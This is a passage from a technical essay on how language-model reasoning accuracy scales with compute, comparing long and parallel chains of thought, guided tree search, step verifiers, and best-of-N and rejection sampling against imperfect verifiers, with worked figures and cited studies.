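With α = 0.3 and a perfect check on the results, the three simplest kinds of execution give:

| Split of eight blocks | Execution always finishes in the same block | Execution always takes two blocks | Execution works at once half the time, otherwise never |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of eight | 94% | 92% | 47% |
| Two chains of four | 94% | 88% | 62% |
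| Four chains of two | 94% | 76% | 69% |
| Eight chains of one | 94% | 0% | 73% |

Long chains do better when execution is slow, because a short chain may find the strategy and then run out of tokens before completing it. But if execution can fail permanently, short chains have the advantage, since a long one may use most of its tokens on a strategy it will never complete. Hasan and colleagues also proved that when extra blocks help execution, a single long chain becomes the best way to divide the budget equally among chains as workable strategies become very rare. When they gave four models a short sketch of a strategy, two GPT models usually finished within one block, while Claude Opus 4.8 often needed more.

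### A case where the long chain wins exponentially

In the table, the split changes accuracy moderately unless the chains are too short to finish. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) constructed problems where the gap is exponential.

The task uses a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them. The graph has two separate pieces. The solver gets a list of the lines and a starting point, and must say which of two given destinations is in the same piece as the start, so guessing is right half the time.

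In the main construction, each piece is a series of d intersections. From each intersection, two routes lead to the next, one of l steps and one of 2l. The points have random labels, so a solver at an intersection cannot tell which route is shorter. It can only explore outwards from the start, looking up the neighbours of one point at a time.

When d = 10, a chain with only enough steps for the shortest path has to pick the short route at every intersection, which happens at most once in 1,024 tries. A chain three times as long always arrives. It follows one route for l steps and tries another if it hasn't reached the next intersection, taking at most 3l steps per stage. If a checker can recognise a complete path, the short chains need about 1,024 attempts per success, or 341 times as many steps as the single long chain. Majority voting is much less efficient because nearly all the votes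 are guesses. About a million short chains would bring the vote to only 84% accuracy. At d = 20, the short chains need about a million attempts per success with a checker, while the long chain still needs at most three times as many steps as the shortest path.

A long chain has no such advantage in the ordinary search tree. Random attempts take more work there than a systematic search, but the work grows exponentially with depth for both, because a wrong step shows up only at a leaf. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' graph, reaching the next intersection confirms that the route so far is good, so a long chain can deal with its mistakes one stage at a time, and the work for each stage adds up instead of multiplying. A short chain loses that progress when it stops. So I think the result depends more on whether the solver can confirm partial progress than on the length of the chain.

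The proof assumes that a chain of thought works like a series of neighbour look-ups and that its length is proportional to the number of look-ups. Mirtaheri and colleagues draw on earlier work on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to argue for this assumption, but say it has no direct theoretical backing.

They also proved a weaker result about transformers themselves, which relies on a standard conjecture that fixed-depth circuits can't solve graph connectivity. A transformer applies a fixed number of layers per token, so a chain of constant length is a shallow circuit, and voting over many such chains adds only a little depth. On some graphs, the vote therefore stays close to 50%, even when the number of chains grows as a power of the graph's size. A single chain can solve the problem if its length grows as a power of the graph's size.

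They first trained small transformers on similar graphs with dead ends added. One model learned from shortest paths, another from direct paths found by depth-first search, and a third from full depth-first explorations, including wrong turns. On graphs with a depth setting of 5, the third model found a valid route every time, the second 11% of the time, and the first never. A solver choosing at random would take the shortest path only once in 768 tries, so the first model apparently couldn't look ahead at all.

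The second model could learn to explore for itself. On smaller graphs, Mirtaheri and colleagues repeatedly trained it on its own successful chains, including some in which it had recovered from wrong turns. After four rounds, its success rate rose from 21% to 92%, and its chains grew longer.

They then tested three existing reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, on a two-stage version, using chains of up to 4,096 tokens and votes over as many as 64 chains. The models needed roughly 1,000 tokens to do better than chance, partly because they first described how they would approach the problem. Voting over shorter chains hardly helped.

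Other tasks give mixed results. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested a Gemma3 model on long sequences of simple steps, and majority voting with the same number of tokens was much less accurate than a chain of thought. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025) compared models that backtrack in a single chain with parallel sampling at equal compute. Backtracking did better on Sudoku but worse on CountDown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. A wrong entry in Sudoku often becomes apparent before the grid is full, whereas a bad first step in CountDown may look fine until the end, so being able to check partial progress could explain the difference. Qin and Alvarez-Melis instead attribute it to training, which can lock a model into a poor search strategy or discourage it from reasoning without writing the steps down.

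### When another chain becomes the better purchase

Mirtaheri and colleagues report that, for the small model trained on full explorations, one longer chain beat several shorter ones at any fixed total of tokens. In their discussion, however, they conclude that parallel attempts become more efficient once chains are long enough, because extra length brings diminishing returns. They don't reconcile the two statements.

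In idealized search, adding a second chain must eventually work better than lengthening the first, because extra room doesn't help once a chain has enough to finish its search. If such a chain still fails 10% of the time because of random slips, doubling its length leaves accuracy at 90%, while adding a second independent chain and a reliable checker raises it to 99%. Long chains also take more computation per token, since a transformer's computation grows with the square of the text's length.

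In practice, a model may stop exploring well before it reaches its token limit. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same mathematics and coding questions several times, either independently or after seeing earlier answers. Independent answers, combined by a vote or by tests, gave better results. Longer input didn't seem to explain the difference, because adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each question barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on single coding answers, which was 63.2% with the added code and 62.2% without it.

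The models did explore less when they could see earlier answers. They wrote shorter reasoning and gave more similar solutions. On one programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth answers, even though the program failed the same test each time.

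## How much does guidance at each step change the curve?

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write, so it favors some next steps over others. The searches described so far ignored these probabilities. A solver can use a guide, which ranks the next steps before the solver tries them, or a verifier, which judges each step after the solver has written it. A guide mainly changes how many tokens a solution takes. A verifier can also save tokens, but its mistakes may keep accuracy below 100% however large the budget.

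### Trying the likeliest steps first

Suppose the guide gives the right next step probability q at every node on the solution path. A path of d steps then has probability q^d. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) introduced Levin tree search, which uses such probabilities to guarantee a limit on the work the search does.

The search keeps a list of nodes that it has reached but not yet expanded, meaning that it hasn't generated their next steps. It gives each node a cost, the node's depth divided by the probability of the path to it. It then expands the cheapest node, adds the resulting next steps to the list, and repeats. If π is the probability of the solution path, the search needs at most

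d/π

expansions to reach the solution.

To prove this, let c be the cost of the solution. When the search reaches the solution, every node already expanded has a cost of at most c. Each explored branch adds at most as many nodes as the depth of its last node, and that depth is at most c times the last node's probability. The probabilities of these last nodes add up to at most 1, so the search has expanded at most c nodes. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) compares the probability to a litre of water poured in at the root, which divides unevenly among the branches but still adds up to a litre at their ends.

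Dividing by probability alone would not work. If an early step leads into an endless chain of nodes with one continuation each, the probability never falls along the chain, and a search that always expands the most probable node may follow it forever.

With d = 20 and q = 0.9, the solution path has a probability of 12%, and the limit is about 165 expansions. Lowering q to 0.5 raises the limit to about 21 million. (Orseau and colleagues also count the start node, which adds 5% to both limits.) An unguided search over b options corresponds to q = 1/b, so a search guided with probability q takes as many expansions as an unguided search with 1/q options at each node, and 1/q is the effective branching factor.

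| q | Effective branching factor | Most expansions at depth 20 | Extra levels from a tenfold budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 165 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1,700 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 25,000 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 21 million | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 70 billion | 2 |

If the solver writes out three next steps at each expansion, 165 expansions take about 25,000 tokens. Writing out the full tree, with three options per step and a depth of 20, would take 260 billion tokens.

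If the guide always gave the right step a probability of 0.9, the solver would hardly need to search, since it could follow the favourite at each node and finish in 20 steps. The bound is useful when the favourite is sometimes wrong, but then the guide's average confidence is misleading. Suppose each node has two options, and the guide gives its favourite 0.9 and is right nine times out of ten. A typical 20-step solution then includes two steps to which the guide gave only 0.1, and the limit rises from 165 to about 13,000 expansions. A single very surprising step can raise it further. If the guide gives the first step 0.001 and the other nineteen 0.9, the limit is about 148,000. The q in the formula is the geometric mean of the probabilities the guide gives to the correct steps, so one very low probability can reduce it sharply. The windmill problem, whose solution begins with an odd choice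 of line, may be hard for this reason even for a solver that finds every later step obvious.

The bound can also be too high. With two options per step and q = 0.5, the guide provides no information, and the whole tree has 2.1 million nodes, a tenth of the bound. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* shows that the bound is too high by a factor of at most roughly the depth times one less than the number of options. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the curve without changing how fast the number of nodes searched grows with depth.

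Sampling complete attempts from the guide, and starting again after each failure, also takes d/π steps on average, but it isn't guaranteed to finish by then. With q = 0.9, 165 steps are enough for eight attempts, which have a 65% chance of finding a solution, while Levin tree search is certain to have finished. However, sampling benefits from every solution in the tree, whereas the bound for Levin tree search depends only on the solution with the lowest d/π. If a problem has 1,000 solutions of 20 steps, each with probability 0.0001, sampling needs about 200 steps on average, and the bound for Levin tree search is 200,000.

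### A language model as its own guide

In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) ran Levin tree search on text, guided by the probability the model assigns to each step it writes. This guidance needs no extra queries, whereas the usual Tree of Thoughts search also queries the model to rate each partial solution.

Their version has a weaker guarantee for two reasons. The model samples only three next steps at each node, so the tree may not contain the right one. The search also stops at the first finished answer, right or wrong, so the bound applies to the work needed to reach any answer, not necessarily a correct one. Accuracy leveled off as the budget grew. On the simplest problems in Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, it stopped rising at 15 generated steps. Once every search has ended, the remaining budget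 goes unused.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Levin tree search solved 33% of Blocksworld problems that need two moves, 18% of those that need six and 6.5% of those that need twelve. A depth-first search guided by the model's ratings solved 20%, 9% and 0%. Pendurkar and Sharon gave each task a large enough budget for the depth-first search to finish, so it didn't fail for lack of tokens. They attribute its failures to the way it commits to one early step and explores everything below that step before trying another. All four models they tested were small and from 2024, and the low scores on two-move problems suggest that many failures had little to do with the number of moves needed.

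### What a verifier keeps and what it throws away

We now replace the guide with a verifier. The solver writes out all b next steps at a node. The verifier accepts a step on the solution path with probability τ and any other step with probability f. The solver expands every accepted step and permanently discards the rest.

The solution path survives only if the verifier accepts all d of its steps, which has probability τ^d. With τ = 0.98 and d = 20, that is 67%. More tokens cannot raise this probability, because the solver never returns to a rejected step. Raising it to 95% would require a true acceptance rate, τ, of 99.74%. The formula is nearly the same as the one for Lu and colleagues' skipped branches, and the per-problem curve levels off in the same way. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, derive an equivalent limit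 in which only the branch points on the path count, so a long solution path may be more likely to survive than its length suggests if logic forces most of its steps.

False acceptances affect the cost. Every continuation of a wrong step is also wrong, so each wrong node that survives has on average b·f surviving children. If b·f is below 1, wrong branches die out after a few levels and the total work grows in proportion to depth. If it is above 1, they multiply, and the work grows exponentially. With five options per step and τ close to 1, the expected number of accepted nodes is:

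| False acceptance rate | b·f | Depth 20 | Depth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 35 | 71 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 188 | 696 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 24,000 | 80 million |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3.4 million | 3.5 trillion |

The solver also has to write the rejected steps, so the 35 accepted nodes in the first row take about 8,600 tokens, and the 3.4 million in the last row take about 420 million. Without a verifier, the tree of depth 20 would take six quadrillion. Even a poor verifier saves many tokens, but deep searches need few tokens only when f is below 1/b. Near that threshold, a small improvement in the verifier greatly reduces the work. Lowering f from 0.3 to 0.2 cuts it by a factor of 127 at depth 20 and more than 100,000 at depth 40.

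Removing duplicates can have a similar effect. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) points out that text search trees contain many steps that differ only in wording, and that search algorithms explore each of them separately. If two of five options are paraphrases of the others, merging them lowers b from 5 to 3. With f = 0.3, b·f then falls from 1.5 to 0.9, and the wrong branches die out.

Rechecking raises the ceiling but enlarges the search. Suppose the verifier checks each step twice and the solver keeps the step if either check accepts it. A true acceptance rate of 0.98 becomes 0.9996, and the solution path survives 99% of the time. But f also rises. If f was 0.1, it becomes 0.19, and the number of accepted nodes at depth 20 goes from 35 to about 140. If f was 0.2, it becomes 0.36, which raises b·f to 1.8 and the number of nodes from 188 to about half a million.

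### When the verifier's mistakes go together

These figures all assume that the verifier's errors are independent, but a real verifier's errors are probably correlated. Suppose it always accepts correct steps on half the problems and accepts them 96% of the time on the other half. Its average acceptance rate is still 98%, but the solution path survives on 72% of problems at depth 20 instead of 67%, and on 51% at depth 100 instead of 13%. Correlated errors can therefore raise the average ceiling. They also make rechecking less useful, because a verifier that rejects an unusual but correct step will probably reject it again. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* combines the scores of several verifiers, which should help to the extent that they make different mistakes.

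Correlated false acceptances do more harm. If an error looks plausible, the steps that follow from it may too, so b·f can exceed 1 inside some wrong branches even when its average is well below 1.

Phua and colleagues found one source of correlated errors. They trained transformers with about 6 million parameters on written-out searches for logic problems with 50 true-or-false variables. The decision to backtrack should depend only on the current position, but the standard transformers made different decisions at identical positions reached by different routes. A model rechecking a step in a long chain of thought may have the same problem, since it also reads its earlier attempts.

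Blocking the model's attention to earlier steps removed this dependence. When a program also wrote out the current position at each step, the modified model solved 93% of the problems. When the search made the same choices of what to try next but backtracked only once a contradiction was visible, it solved 32%. With a perfect detector of dead ends, it solved all of them. The modified model's success without attention to earlier steps counts against Xiang and colleagues' suggestion that a model benefits from having its failed branches in view, at least for models this small. But the perfect detector did not make up for poor choices. A standard transformer combined with it solved only 46% of the problems on average, and results varied greatly between training runs.

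### Exact checks on formal proofs

Even a verifier that makes no logical mistakes can have a high false acceptance rate, because a valid step may not lead to a solution. For example, Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, accepts every valid step, including useless ones.

In *VERITAS*, Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested a search built around Lean on 244 theorems, mostly from mathematics competitions. A model first wrote five complete proofs of each theorem. If all five failed, the system kept the opening steps that Lean had accepted, showed the model Lean's error messages, and asked it to continue from those steps. This raised the share of theorems proved from 71.7% to 86.9% with Claude Haiku 5.5, and from 61.1% to 82.8% with GPT-6 Luna.

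The search also doubled the total cost with one model and multiplied it by 2.5 with the other, so some of the gain may come from making more attempts. But more attempts without feedback seem to help much less. Acharya and colleagues tested a method that drafted proof outlines for automated tools to complete, without showing the model Lean's messages. It cost about twice as much as their search and added two theorems with Haiku and four with Luna, while the search added 37 and 53.

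Little of the gain came from deep search. The trees averaged about five partial proofs with Haiku and three with Luna, and no tree was more than four levels deep. The system found about 70% of the additional proofs by the end of its first round of new attempts. When the tree was removed, so that every attempt started from the beginning of the theorem, the system proved two fewer theorems with one model and two more with the other. The exact check seems to have helped mainly by showing the model where a nearly correct proof went wrong.

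A second, fallible verifier in the same system shows the trade-off between τ and cost. After the first five attempts, a model estimated the probability that further search would succeed, and theorems below 10% got a fifth of the usual number of rounds. Without this filter, the search cost 41% more and proved one more theorem with Haiku, and cost 26% more and proved five more with Luna.

### Learned verifiers at small and large budgets

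Most reasoning problems have no equivalent of Lean, so developers train models to score the steps. A process reward model estimates whether a step is correct, while a value model estimates whether a partial solution will end in the right answer. Many systems use the scores in a beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) made an early and influential comparison in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters*. They tested a PaLM 2 model on competition mathematics, generating up to 256 answers per question. Beam search was more accurate than picking the best of many independent answers when the budget was small, but less accurate when it was large. The pattern also depended on a question's difficulty, defined by how often the model solved it unaided. On easier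 questions, beam search got worse as its budget grew, sometimes because it favoured repetitive steps or solutions of only one or two steps. It was consistently better on moderately hard questions, and no method helped much on the hardest. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they nearly matched the accuracy of picking the best of many answers with a quarter of the computation.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar crossing on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark. They measured coverage, which doesn't depend on how the final answer is chosen. On GSM8K, beam search with a process reward model was more than 20 percentage points ahead of repeated sampling when each produced one finished solution. It had fallen behind by the time each produced 16, and trailed by about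 five points at 32. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions.

Yu and colleagues counted only finished solutions, which favoured beam search in the comparison. Their beam search generated eight candidates for every step it kept, so it used roughly eight times as many tokens per solution. At equal token budgets, its early lead would shrink or disappear, and its later deficit would be larger.

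Such a crossing is unavoidable because step-by-step search has a ceiling and independent attempts don't. In the running example, a verifier with τ = 0.98 limits coverage to 67% when the solution is 20 steps deep, while nine independent attempts with a 12% success rate each reach 69%. Beam search ranks candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them, so its ceiling isn't exactly τ^d, but it can fail in the same way. In 77% to 89% of the unsolved cases that Yu and colleagues examined, the value model had at some point discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

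The two studies disagree about hard problems. Yu and colleagues found that search fell furthest behind independent attempts on the harder levels of MATH, while Snell and colleagues found it most useful on moderately hard questions. One likely reason is that they measured success differently. Snell and colleagues compared the accuracy of submitted answers, so a weak verifier could also pick the wrong answer from the independent attempts. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, which counts a correct attempt as a success even if no verifier would choose it.

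### Why more candidates can help less

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer a formula for how many candidates a noisy verifier can handle. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. One candidate is correct and better than the rest by Δ. With more wrong candidates, the luckiest of them gets a higher score, by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) for n candidates in all. This bonus is smaller than the correct candidate's advantage as long as n is below

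1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

If the advantage equals the noise, the limit is between two and three candidates. If the advantage is twice the noise, the limit is eight, and if it is three times the noise, the limit is 91, so a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much wider search.

The formula assumes that only one candidate is correct, however many the solver generates. But when a solver draws more samples from the same model, the number of correct candidates should grow too. With the noise Dalal and colleagues assume, a candidate with a higher score is then always more likely to be correct, so picking the top score from a larger pool never lowers accuracy. Accuracy could fall in that case only if certain wrong steps systematically received scores that were too high.

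One experiment changed only the verifier. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. With a process reward model, widening the beam from one to four raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. When steps were scored by the models' own confidence in the text, accuracy stayed flat for one model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two. Random noise in the scores is unlikely to make search less accurate than no search, so the models may have been confident in fluent steps that were wrong.

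Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, added random noise to a verifier's scores and compared beam search with a new method. The new method proposes a next step, accepts it with a probability that depends on its score, and otherwise proposes another, up to five times. It builds several chains this way and takes a vote over their answers. Accuracy generally fell as the noise increased, but on science questions the new method lost much less than beam search. These tests used only 100 questions per benchmark and a generator with 1.5 billion parameters.

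Even without added noise, beam search did poorly on questions unlike the verifier's training data. Wider beams stayed competitive on competition mathematics close to that data, but on science questions accuracy started to fall at a width of about three. Averaged over five benchmarks, beam search that ranked steps by correctness generated 34 times as many tokens as a single ordinary attempt but scored 46.0%, compared with 47.9% for the single attempt.

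Part of the problem was that a step can be correct but useless, as with Lean. Restating the question is one example. Ranking partial solutions by their estimated chance of reaching the right answer raised beam search's accuracy to 58.7%, and Fadeeva and colleagues' method, which combined this estimate with the score for correctness, reached 63.1%.

That method generated about 15,000 tokens per question, about the same number as a plain majority vote over 25 attempts, which scored 56.2%. But the verifier was much larger than the generator and had to read all the generated text, so the method took 6.5 times as much computation as the vote. A plot of accuracy against generated tokens would greatly understate the computation that guidance required.

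### Going back when the scores turn out wrong

If permanent rejection causes the ceiling, a solver might do better by treating scores as provisional. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows when this is guaranteed to help.

Small errors can build up in a solver that only moves forward. In one example, the solver writes a string of the letters a, b and c, and any string without a c is good. The verifier estimates the chance that a partial string will end up good, but it overrates strings that end in a by, say, 10%. At each position, the solver then picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. After 10,000 letters it has written about 5,240 a's, nearly five standard deviations above the expected 5,000. Every string is still good, but the answers are less varied than they should be.

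In their second example, the verifier scores each choice one step late, so its score cannot help a solver that only moves forward. A solver that can step back could use the late score to undo a bad choice.

Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, is a random walk on the tree of partial answers. Half the time it stays where it is. Otherwise it moves to one of the next steps or back to the previous one. The weight of each next step is the model's probability for it times the verifier's score for the result, and the weight of going back is the verifier's score for the current position. If the verifier overrates a position by some factor, the weights of entering it and of going back from it are both too large by that factor. These errors cancel, so in the long run, how often the walk visits each finished answer depends only on the model's probability for that answer and its final score.

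The main guarantee assumes that the check on finished answers is exact and that every score for a partial answer is within a factor r of the true value. The number of moves in the walk then grows roughly as d²·r⁴. The walk may stop at an unfinished answer, so the solver may have to repeat it a number of times proportional to d, which makes the total grow roughly as d³. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the work by about eight, whereas in the table of false acceptance rates, going from depth 20 to depth 40 with b·f = 2 multiplies it by a million.

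The second assumption excludes the kind of error that produces the τ^d ceiling. If a verifier gives a good partial answer a score of zero, the score is wrong by an infinite factor and the walk never enters that branch. The method can recover from a score that is too low but above zero. The assumption allows scores that are wrong by a factor of ten, but r⁴ is then 10,000.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs no exact final check and limits the errors only on average over good answers. The walk then gives most good answers a reasonable share of the probability, but the number of moves grows as d⁵.

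The experiments used small tasks, such as completing strings of brackets and writing test cases for a simple Python function. On the test cases, the walk matched the intended range of lengths better than a forward-only sampler that used the same verifier. But it needed more computation in most of the experiments.

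## What limit does an imperfect check on final answers impose?

A verifier that checks individual steps can discard the path to the solution. When a verifier checks only final answers, rejecting a correct answer does less harm because the solver can try again, but accepting a wrong one does more harm because the solver submits it and stops.

Take a solver that writes complete, independent attempts at one problem and submits the first answer that the verifier accepts. Each attempt is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. One attempt therefore gives a correct, accepted answer with probability a = τp, and an accepted answer of either kind with probability

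s = τp + f(1 − p).

To succeed on attempt k, the solver needs the verifier to reject k − 1 answers and then accept a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding these up over N attempts gives

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The formula's first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are correct. This share is the precision ceiling, and accuracy cannot exceed it however many attempts the system makes. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the formula also holds for a system that writes all N attempts and picks one of the accepted answers at random, so attempts after the first acceptance do not improve accuracy.

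With p = 0.05, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, accuracy is 4.5% after one attempt and 30% after ten, and it never exceeds 49%. The verifier's error rates are low, but the solver produces 19 wrong answers for every correct one, so the verifier accepts slightly more wrong answers (5% of 19) than correct ones (90% of 1). If p is 0.005, there are 199 wrong answers for every correct one, and the same verifier limits accuracy to 8%.

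| Attempts | Coverage, p = 0.05 | Accuracy, p = 0.05 | Coverage, p = 0.005 | Accuracy, p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 49% | 39% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 49% | 99% | 8.3% |

The verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by τ/f, which is 18 here, so odds of 1 to 19 become 18 to 19. Raising τ to 100% would lift the accuracy ceiling at p = 0.05 only from 49% to 51%, while halving f would lift it to 65%. A ceiling of 90% requires an f of about 0.5% when p is 0.05, and about 0.05% when p is 0.005. Even a verifier that accepts every correct answer and only one in 10,000 wrong answers has a ceiling of 50% on a problem the solver gets right once in 10,000 attempts.

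Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive an equivalent ceiling, expressed as an improvement of p(1 − p)(τ − f)/s over a single attempt. A verifier that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often therefore adds nothing. They also show that the solver needs 1/s attempts on average to get an acceptance. In the example, that is 2.1 attempts at p = 0.5, 10.8 at p = 0.05 and 18.4 at p = 0.005. The average never exceeds 1/f, which is 20, however hard the problem. On a problem it cannot solve, a solver using 400 tokens per attempt, as in the tree of depth 8, would submit a wrong answer after an average of 8,000 tokens.

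A reasoning model that proposes answers, checks them and tries again within one chain of thought would follow the same curve if its attempts were independent. Its traces would grow longer as problems got harder, then level off at a length that depends on how often it accepts a wrong answer.

False acceptances barely reduce accuracy at small budgets. With p = 0.05, the solver reaches 12.9% accuracy after three attempts if f is zero and 12.3% if f is 0.05. After 30 attempts, the figures are 75% and 46%.

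Accuracy never falls along this curve, because another attempt matters only when the verifier has rejected every earlier answer and the solver has nothing to submit. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a version of the formula for systems that submit a rejected answer when nothing passes. At p = 0.05, submitting a rejected answer raises accuracy by half a percentage point with one attempt, and the gain shrinks as attempts increase. With this rule, accuracy falls with more attempts only if the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one.

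*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested a prediction of this kind on all 144 pairings of 12 models as solver and verifier. It estimated each pair's eventual gain from the verifier's error rates, then let the solver retry until the verifier accepted an answer, up to a maximum of ten attempts. The estimates matched the measured gains much better at ten attempts than at three, as expected if they describe a limit that the gains approach gradually.

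### Submitting the answer with the highest score

Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no. In best-of-N selection, the system writes N answers and submits the one with the highest score. More attempts can lower accuracy, because a new wrong answer can score higher than a correct one.

Imagine a scorer with three possible scores, and a solver whose attempts are correct 30% of the time:

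| Score | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0% | 1% |
| Middle | 25% | 5% |
| Low | 5% | 64% |

The scorer is quite good. It ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 87% of the time, counting ties as half. Its only serious fault is that it gives its highest score to a rare kind of wrong answer.

With ten attempts, the chance that none of them gets the high score is 0.99^10, or 90.4%. The chance that all ten get the low score is 0.69^10, or 2.4%. The best score is therefore the middle one 88% of the time, and five-sixths of the answers with that score are correct. Adding the small contribution from the low score gives the peak accuracy of 73.5%. With 256 attempts, the system submits an answer with the high score 92% of the time.

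| Attempts | Coverage | Highest score | First answer with a middle or high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| 10 | 97% | 73.5% | 79% |
| 64 | over 99.99% | 44% | 81% |
| 256 | over 99.99% | 6% | 81% |

In the last column, the system uses the same scores for a yes-or-no check. The high-scoring mistakes still pass, but they make up only 1 in 31 of the accepted answers, and accuracy levels off at 81%. The decline in the third column therefore comes from how the system uses the scores. An evaluator who saw only that column might conclude that the model's attempts were getting worse, although every attempt is as likely to be correct as the first.

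Scores on a continuous scale can behave in the same way. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, assume that the scores of correct answers follow one bell curve and those of wrong answers another. With few attempts, the averages matter most. With many, the winning score comes from the far upper end of a curve, so the wider curve wins. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores, accuracy rises and then falls towards zero. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one after about

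exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

attempts. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4, that is 23 attempts. If the wider curve has a standard deviation of 1.3 instead, it is about 260. A modest change in the scorer can therefore move the turning point by a factor of ten.

Correct answers can instead score lower on average than incorrect ones but vary more. Accuracy then falls at first and recovers later as the token budget grows. If both groups' scores vary equally and correct answers score higher on average, accuracy approaches 100%, but much more slowly than coverage does.

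Yano and colleagues also scored real answers with six reward models, which are trained to rate answers. The answers came from 2,878 pairings of a problem with a solver, with 10,000 attempts for each. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which is the combination that causes accuracy to decline. Accuracy under best-of-N often rose slowly, levelled off or fell while coverage kept rising.

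They proposed stopping early when the spread of scores suggests a coming decline. This saved attempts and improved accuracy where a decline occurred, but it did not help where accuracy was still rising.

A better scorer can keep accuracy rising over the same range. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose from 32, 64 and 128 answers to competition mathematics problems, with accuracies of 53.0%, 50.4% and 51.0%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained by rewarding it for correct verdicts, reached 73.8%, 76.2% and 79.0%. The test has only 500 problems, so the first model's accuracy is better described as flat than as falling.

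### What the strictest threshold determines

Setting a threshold turns a score into a yes-or-no check. Each threshold has its own τ and f, and plotting τ against f for all thresholds gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this curve and the single-attempt success rate are the only properties of the verifier and model that affect accuracy on a problem, both for best-of-N and for rejection sampling, which submits the first answer that scores above a threshold.

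In their analysis, a solver using rejection sampling uses a larger budget by raising the threshold, so it samples more answers before accepting one. As the budget grows, rejection sampling and best-of-N approach the same accuracy. This limit is the precision ceiling with τ/f measured at the strictest thresholds, where the ROC curve leaves the origin. If the ratio there is 18 and p is 0.05, the limit is again 49%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, the limit is 100%.

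Best-of-N can lose accuracy as N grows only if the ROC curve is not concave. A concave ROC curve never gets steeper from left to right, which means that an answer with a higher score is always at least as likely to be correct. The curve in the three-score example is not concave, because it starts flat, where only wrong answers get the highest score, and then rises steeply. Rejection sampling would fare no better there with a threshold that accepts only the highest score, since every answer it accepted would be wrong.

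When the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of attempts. Best-of-N writes all N answers even when the first is excellent, while rejection sampling can stop early and use the saved attempts on runs that start badly. However, rejection sampling takes an unpredictable amount of time per run and is harder to run in parallel.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy at small budgets does not determine accuracy at large ones. For any accuracy curve measured up to some budget, some verifiers consistent with it lead to 0% accuracy as the budget grows, and others lead to 100%. Requiring the curve to be concave rules out the decline, but accuracy could still level off or rise as far as 100%.

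A small change to the three-score example shows how this can happen. Suppose the scorer gives the 1% of deceptive answers a low score instead of a high one. Best-of-4 accuracy rises only from 63% to 65%, but best-of-256 accuracy rises from 6% to 83%. With a few attempts, accuracy depends mostly on whether the scorer gives poor answers low scores, while with hundreds it depends on whether the few answers with the highest scores are correct.

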